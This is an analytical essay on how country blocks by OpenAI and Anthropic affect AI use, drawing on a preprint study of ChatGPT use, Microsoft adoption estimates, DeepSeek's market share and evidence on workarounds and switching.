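Most of the people whom OpenAI and Anthropic turn away want to translate a letter, fix a program or polish an essay, and few want to train a rival model. When a provider blocks their country, they can keep using its service through a workaround, switch to another model, or do without. If most find workarounds, the block makes access riskier and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, whereas if most switch, the block sends customers to other developers.

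### ChatGPT in scientific papers

The most detailed evidence on workarounds concerns scientists and dates from 2023 and early 2024. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. If OpenAI's block worked, papers from China, Russia and Iran should have shown fewer signs than papers from countries that OpenAI served. They collected preprints dated up to March 2024: 233,997 in biology and medicine, and 106,357 from arXiv, a server used mainly for computer science, physics and mathematics.

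To build a detector, they took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and had ChatGPT rewrite each one, using one of six instructions such as "Please polish the following abstract. Be clear". This produced 5,000 pairs of original and rewritten abstracts for the biomedical papers and 20,000 for arXiv. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and used others less than human authors do. The researchers trained four standard statistical models to tell the two kinds of abstract apart by their words. Each model estimated the probability that ChatGPT had polished an abstract, and the researchers counted the abstract as polished if the average of the four probabilities was above 50%.

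They tested the detector on abstracts it had not seen, in 10,000 simulated mixtures of original and polished texts. Its estimates of the polished share were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points for biomedical papers and 3.1 for arXiv. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was off by 2.9 and 11.1 points. The researchers also tried 70 published papers whose authors had declared AI help and 70 older papers from the same journals. A version of the detector trained on those journals classified about 99% of them correctly.

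The detector doesn't seem to mistake non-native English for ChatGPT's, an error that would have ruined the comparison between countries. Among biomedical abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged 2.4% from the countries that OpenAI would later refuse to serve and 2.0% from the others. On arXiv the figures were 2.8% and 4.5%, so the errors there made use in the refused countries look slightly lower, relative to the others, than it was.

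By August 2023, about 12.6% of all the preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 22.3% of those from China and 11.1% of those from countries with access. The researchers counted a paper as lacking access only if none of its authors was in a supported country, so co-authors in supported countries can't explain the difference. From ChatGPT's release to March 2024, after adjusting for field and month, use was 7.9 points higher without access in the biomedical papers and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. Chinese models probably don't account for the early part of this gap, because Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August 2023.

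The results for the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no serious competitor, are less clear. Biomedical papers showed no difference. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower in countries without access, which could be chance. When the researchers classified papers by the location of only the last author, usually the senior one, the arXiv gap grew to 2.9 points and became statistically significant. The block might have held some people back until they found a way round it, but the detector had already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv papers from these countries before ChatGPT was released, which could explain more than half of the gap.

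Bao and colleagues also tested whether using ChatGPT benefited scientists. They compared biomedical preprints by the same senior author and found that those with signs of ChatGPT use ranked only about two percentiles higher in views and downloads over six months. They found no significant link between ChatGPT use and citations or the standing of the journal that later published the paper. When they compared papers by the same first author instead, the link with downloads and abstract views was no longer significant, and ChatGPT-assisted arXiv papers had slightly fewer citations. Losing access to ChatGPT in 2023 may therefore have inconvenienced scientists more than it reduced their influence.

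### How much the block reduced use

Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than British ones did, because they publish in a foreign language. If so, their use could have been high despite the block, and higher still without it. To check this, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use in the first ten weeks was about the same in countries with and without access, and over the full period it was 2.2 points higher in those without access.

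This comparison helps only if demand was really similar across those countries, and later data suggest that it varies a lot. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers published between 2017 and 2025. They listed 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would have contained them anyway. If p is the predicted share and q the actual one, the share of papers written with AI help is at least

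(q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, the word "these" was expected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Out of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word without AI, and AI must have added it to at least 17 of those 67, so at least 25% of abstracts had AI help. Using sets of words instead of a single word gives higher and more realistic estimates.

| Country | Biomedical papers from 2025 with signs of AI help | OpenAI serves it |
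|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | Yes |
| China | 82% | No |
| Taiwan | 80% | Yes |
| Iran | 78% | No |
| Turkey | 67% | Yes |
| Japan | 55% | Yes |
| United States | 39% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 28% | Yes |

Language seems to matter much more than access. The estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports a similar pattern from earlier studies, in which typical AI words were about four times as common in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as in papers from the UK or Australia. But South Korea and Japan differ by 30 percentage points, even though OpenAI serves both and neither has English as an official language. Differences that large could easily hide a moderate effect of the block in a comparison among Asian countries.

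Italy is a better test because access there changed overnight while demand stayed the same. When OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about 50% for two business days and then returned to normal, according to Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It*. The researchers, Kreitmeir and Raschky, also found that Google searches for VPNs jumped the day after the ban, and concluded that programmers had soon found ways around it. But the block was easier to get around in Italy than in China. Many Italians already had accounts and only had to hide their location, while a new user in Shanghai also needed a phone number from a supported country.

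Bao and colleagues concluded that the restrictions had proved ineffective, but their evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that OpenAI's block failed to keep scientists' use low. They point out that the detector infers use from style, that it misses scientists who used ChatGPT for code or data but not for the abstract, and that their six instructions may not be typical. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds and more motivated to look for them.

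The study also predates most of the enforcement. OpenAI cut off its API four months after the last of these preprints, and Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks came later. The 2025 estimates can't show whether people kept using blocked models after that, because they don't identify which model an author used. A biologist in Wuhan who got help with her English that year could have used a free Chinese chatbot or ChatGPT through a VPN.

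### DeepSeek where American services are restricted

Microsoft, which tracks AI use around the world, is the main source on which models people use in these countries. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), published in January, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek's share was around 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story. Microsoft's next edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), updated its figures for overall AI use but not DeepSeek's shares.

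DeepSeek can have few users even with a large share of a small market, so the last column below shows its market share multiplied by the proportion of working-age people who use any AI. This assumes that market share equals share of users.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | People aged 15 to 64 who use AI, late 2025 | Implied DeepSeek users aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
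| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Iran | 25% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Syria | 23% | 7.1% | 1.6% |

These figures are rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates overall AI use. Among Windows computers whose owners let it collect usage data, Microsoft measures the proportion that visit any of 19 AI services. It multiplies that by the share of people who have a computer, then scales up the result to include phones. In countries where few owners share their data, Microsoft mixes the local figure with the world average. For example, if a country's sharing rate is half the world average, half of its estimate comes from the rest of the world.

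Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated DeepSeek's 89% share, but presumably it compared DeepSeek with the other services on its list. The 2025 list included Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot's Kimi, two of DeepSeek's main competitors in China, so the 89% is probably too high. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish news report on the second-quarter 2026 edition, says Microsoft plans to include more services next time and expects China's overall figure to rise.

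Microsoft also has limited data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, as Misra and colleagues warn. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, a Polish news article, official Chinese statistics show much higher AI use in the country than Microsoft's do, and Microsoft counts someone who visits a tool once the same as someone who uses it daily.

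Workarounds could distort the shares too. If Microsoft locates a computer by its network address, a Russian who reaches ChatGPT through a German VPN counts as a German user. That would make ChatGPT look less popular in Russia than it is, and DeepSeek more popular. Relay services are not on the list, so their customers would also be missing. DeepSeek's share could also be understated, because Microsoft can't see a company in Tehran that has downloaded DeepSeek's published weights and runs the model on its own server.

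Despite these errors, DeepSeek clearly has many users in places that American companies refuse to serve. Some may not have chosen it, because Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers made it the default chatbot on some of their phones.

### Workarounds, switching and going without

In 2023 a workaround was often the only way to get a good model, and the preprints suggest that many scientists used one. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers that grew up soon after ChatGPT's release. Some workarounds cost extra money, and others carry risks. Customers of a cheap relay may be cheated or cut off, and people who hold accounts directly with Anthropic may lose them after an identity check.

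Switching became much more attractive in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and offered a capable free chatbot that didn't require a foreign bank card. For everyday tasks such as translation, a user loses little by choosing a model a few months behind the best. But a programmer on a difficult project may lose more, which would explain why Chinese developers still seek out Claude.

Besides DeepSeek, Russians can use Alice, the assistant made by the technology company Yandex, or GigaChat, made by Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Both are on Microsoft's list, but Microsoft published no market shares for them. The 57% of the Russian market that DeepSeek doesn't have must therefore include unknown shares for Russian services and for American ones that people reach through workarounds.

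Users who switch to DeepSeek may also get different answers to political questions. AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that Juan Lavista Ferres, chief data scientist of the Microsoft laboratory that produced the estimates, called DeepSeek good at mathematics and coding but said it answers some political questions in line with China's restrictions on information. For example, a Cuban student who can't open ChatGPT and asks DeepSeek about Taiwan may get an answer that favors the Chinese government's position.

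Some people in blocked countries probably stop using AI or never start, though it is hard to say how many. At the end of 2025, 8.0% of working-age people in Russia used AI, compared with 13.7% in Kazakhstan, which has a similar income per person. The rate was 6.1% in Cuba and 22.7% in the Dominican Republic. Blocks may contribute to these gaps, but AI use was also low in Armenia (6.6%) and Uzbekistan (6.3%), which OpenAI serves. Poverty, poor internet connections and war also reduce AI use, and they affect several of the blocked countries.

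AI use has kept growing despite the blocks. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. All three countries started from a low base, and the estimates for Iran and Russia are among the least reliable. Microsoft attributes the growth in Asia mainly to models that work better in local languages.

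Nobody seems to have surveyed people in these countries about who gave up and why, so we can only infer who is least able to keep access. Large companies have the most options, and programmers can rent a foreign server. The student in Tehran needs a VPN and probably a foreign phone number, and would struggle to pay for an account. Someone older, poorer or less confident with computers may not try. Research on digital piracy that Bao and colleagues cite also suggests that bans discourage casual users more than professional ones.

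Country blocks therefore probably work better against people who are of little concern to providers, such as a schoolteacher in Cuba, than against a military laboratory.

### Whether blocking built up Chinese developers

Critics argue that the blocks give the market to Chinese companies. OpenAI's cutoff in July 2024 seemed to support this, since Chinese companies were offering its customers free tokens within a day. If the critics are right, Chinese developers should have gained users or revenue soon after a block tightened, and gained more in blocked countries than in similar countries with access.

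The timing gives the argument little support. Misra and colleagues estimate that about 8% of working-age people in China used AI before DeepSeek's release in January 2025, which came half a year after the cutoff. That share rose to 20% within months, while the American share stayed at around 25%. A good free product seems to have caused the surge, and ChatGPT's website had been closed to Chinese users all along. Microsoft later put China's figure for the second half of 2025 at 16.3%, so some of the growth may not have lasted, though Microsoft may have averaged the data differently.

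The same estimates show no jump after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025. China's share rose by 0.9 points between the first and second halves of that year, slightly less than the worldwide rise of 1.2 points. But both decisions affected developers and companies, whose spending doesn't appear in counts of visits to AI websites. Neither was aimed mainly at people using a chatbot at home.

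Revenue is a better measure of business customers, but the evidence is mixed. Zhipu AI, one of the companies that courted OpenAI's customers, reported in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale that its revenue rose by about 117% in 2023 and by about 151% in 2024, to 312 million yuan. The faster growth in the year of the cutoff fits the argument. But Zhipu earned most of this money by installing models on customers' own machines, while OpenAI had been selling access through its API. Chinese developers had also started a price war in May 2024, a month before OpenAI sent its warnings, so some customers would have moved anyway.

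DeepSeek has also spread in countries that American companies serve, which suggests that its low price attracts users even without blocking. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. It attributes this to the chatbot being free and requiring no credit card, and to promotion there by Huawei and other Chinese companies. In Ethiopia, which OpenAI serves, DeepSeek's share was 18% according to heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets*, and between 11% and 14% according to the Associated Press.

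If Ethiopia shows roughly how widely people use DeepSeek in a poor country without a block, Cuba's 49% is at least 30 points higher than expected, and blocking could well explain most of the difference. Iran and Syria are only 5 to 14 points above Ethiopia. Many Iranians already use VPNs to get past their own government's filter, so they may find it easier to reach ChatGPT than Cubans do. Few people use DeepSeek in North America and most of Europe, where they can easily access and afford American models.

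Russia is the critics' strongest example, because its government tolerates American models and DeepSeek has 43% of the market. But by Microsoft's figures, only 7.6 million of Russia's roughly 95 million working-age people use AI, and 3.3 million use DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's market share without the block would have been similar to its share in Ethiopia, the block added about two million DeepSeek users. The same figures put DeepSeek's total in China at about 140 million users, but the government there would have kept ChatGPT out even if OpenAI had lifted its block.

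It is unclear how much DeepSeek gains from users in blocked countries. Its chatbot is free, so a user in Minsk brings in no subscription revenue and uses scarce computing power. The longer-term benefits may be greater, because people get used to a product and local developers build on it. Heise online reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has warned about China's growing position in such markets and called for international development banks to invest there. He may be right, but Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from that investment.

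Blocking probably helped Chinese developers more in the business software market, where OpenAI's cutoff forced paying customers to choose another provider. But much of the money stayed with American companies, because customers could move from OpenAI to Microsoft.
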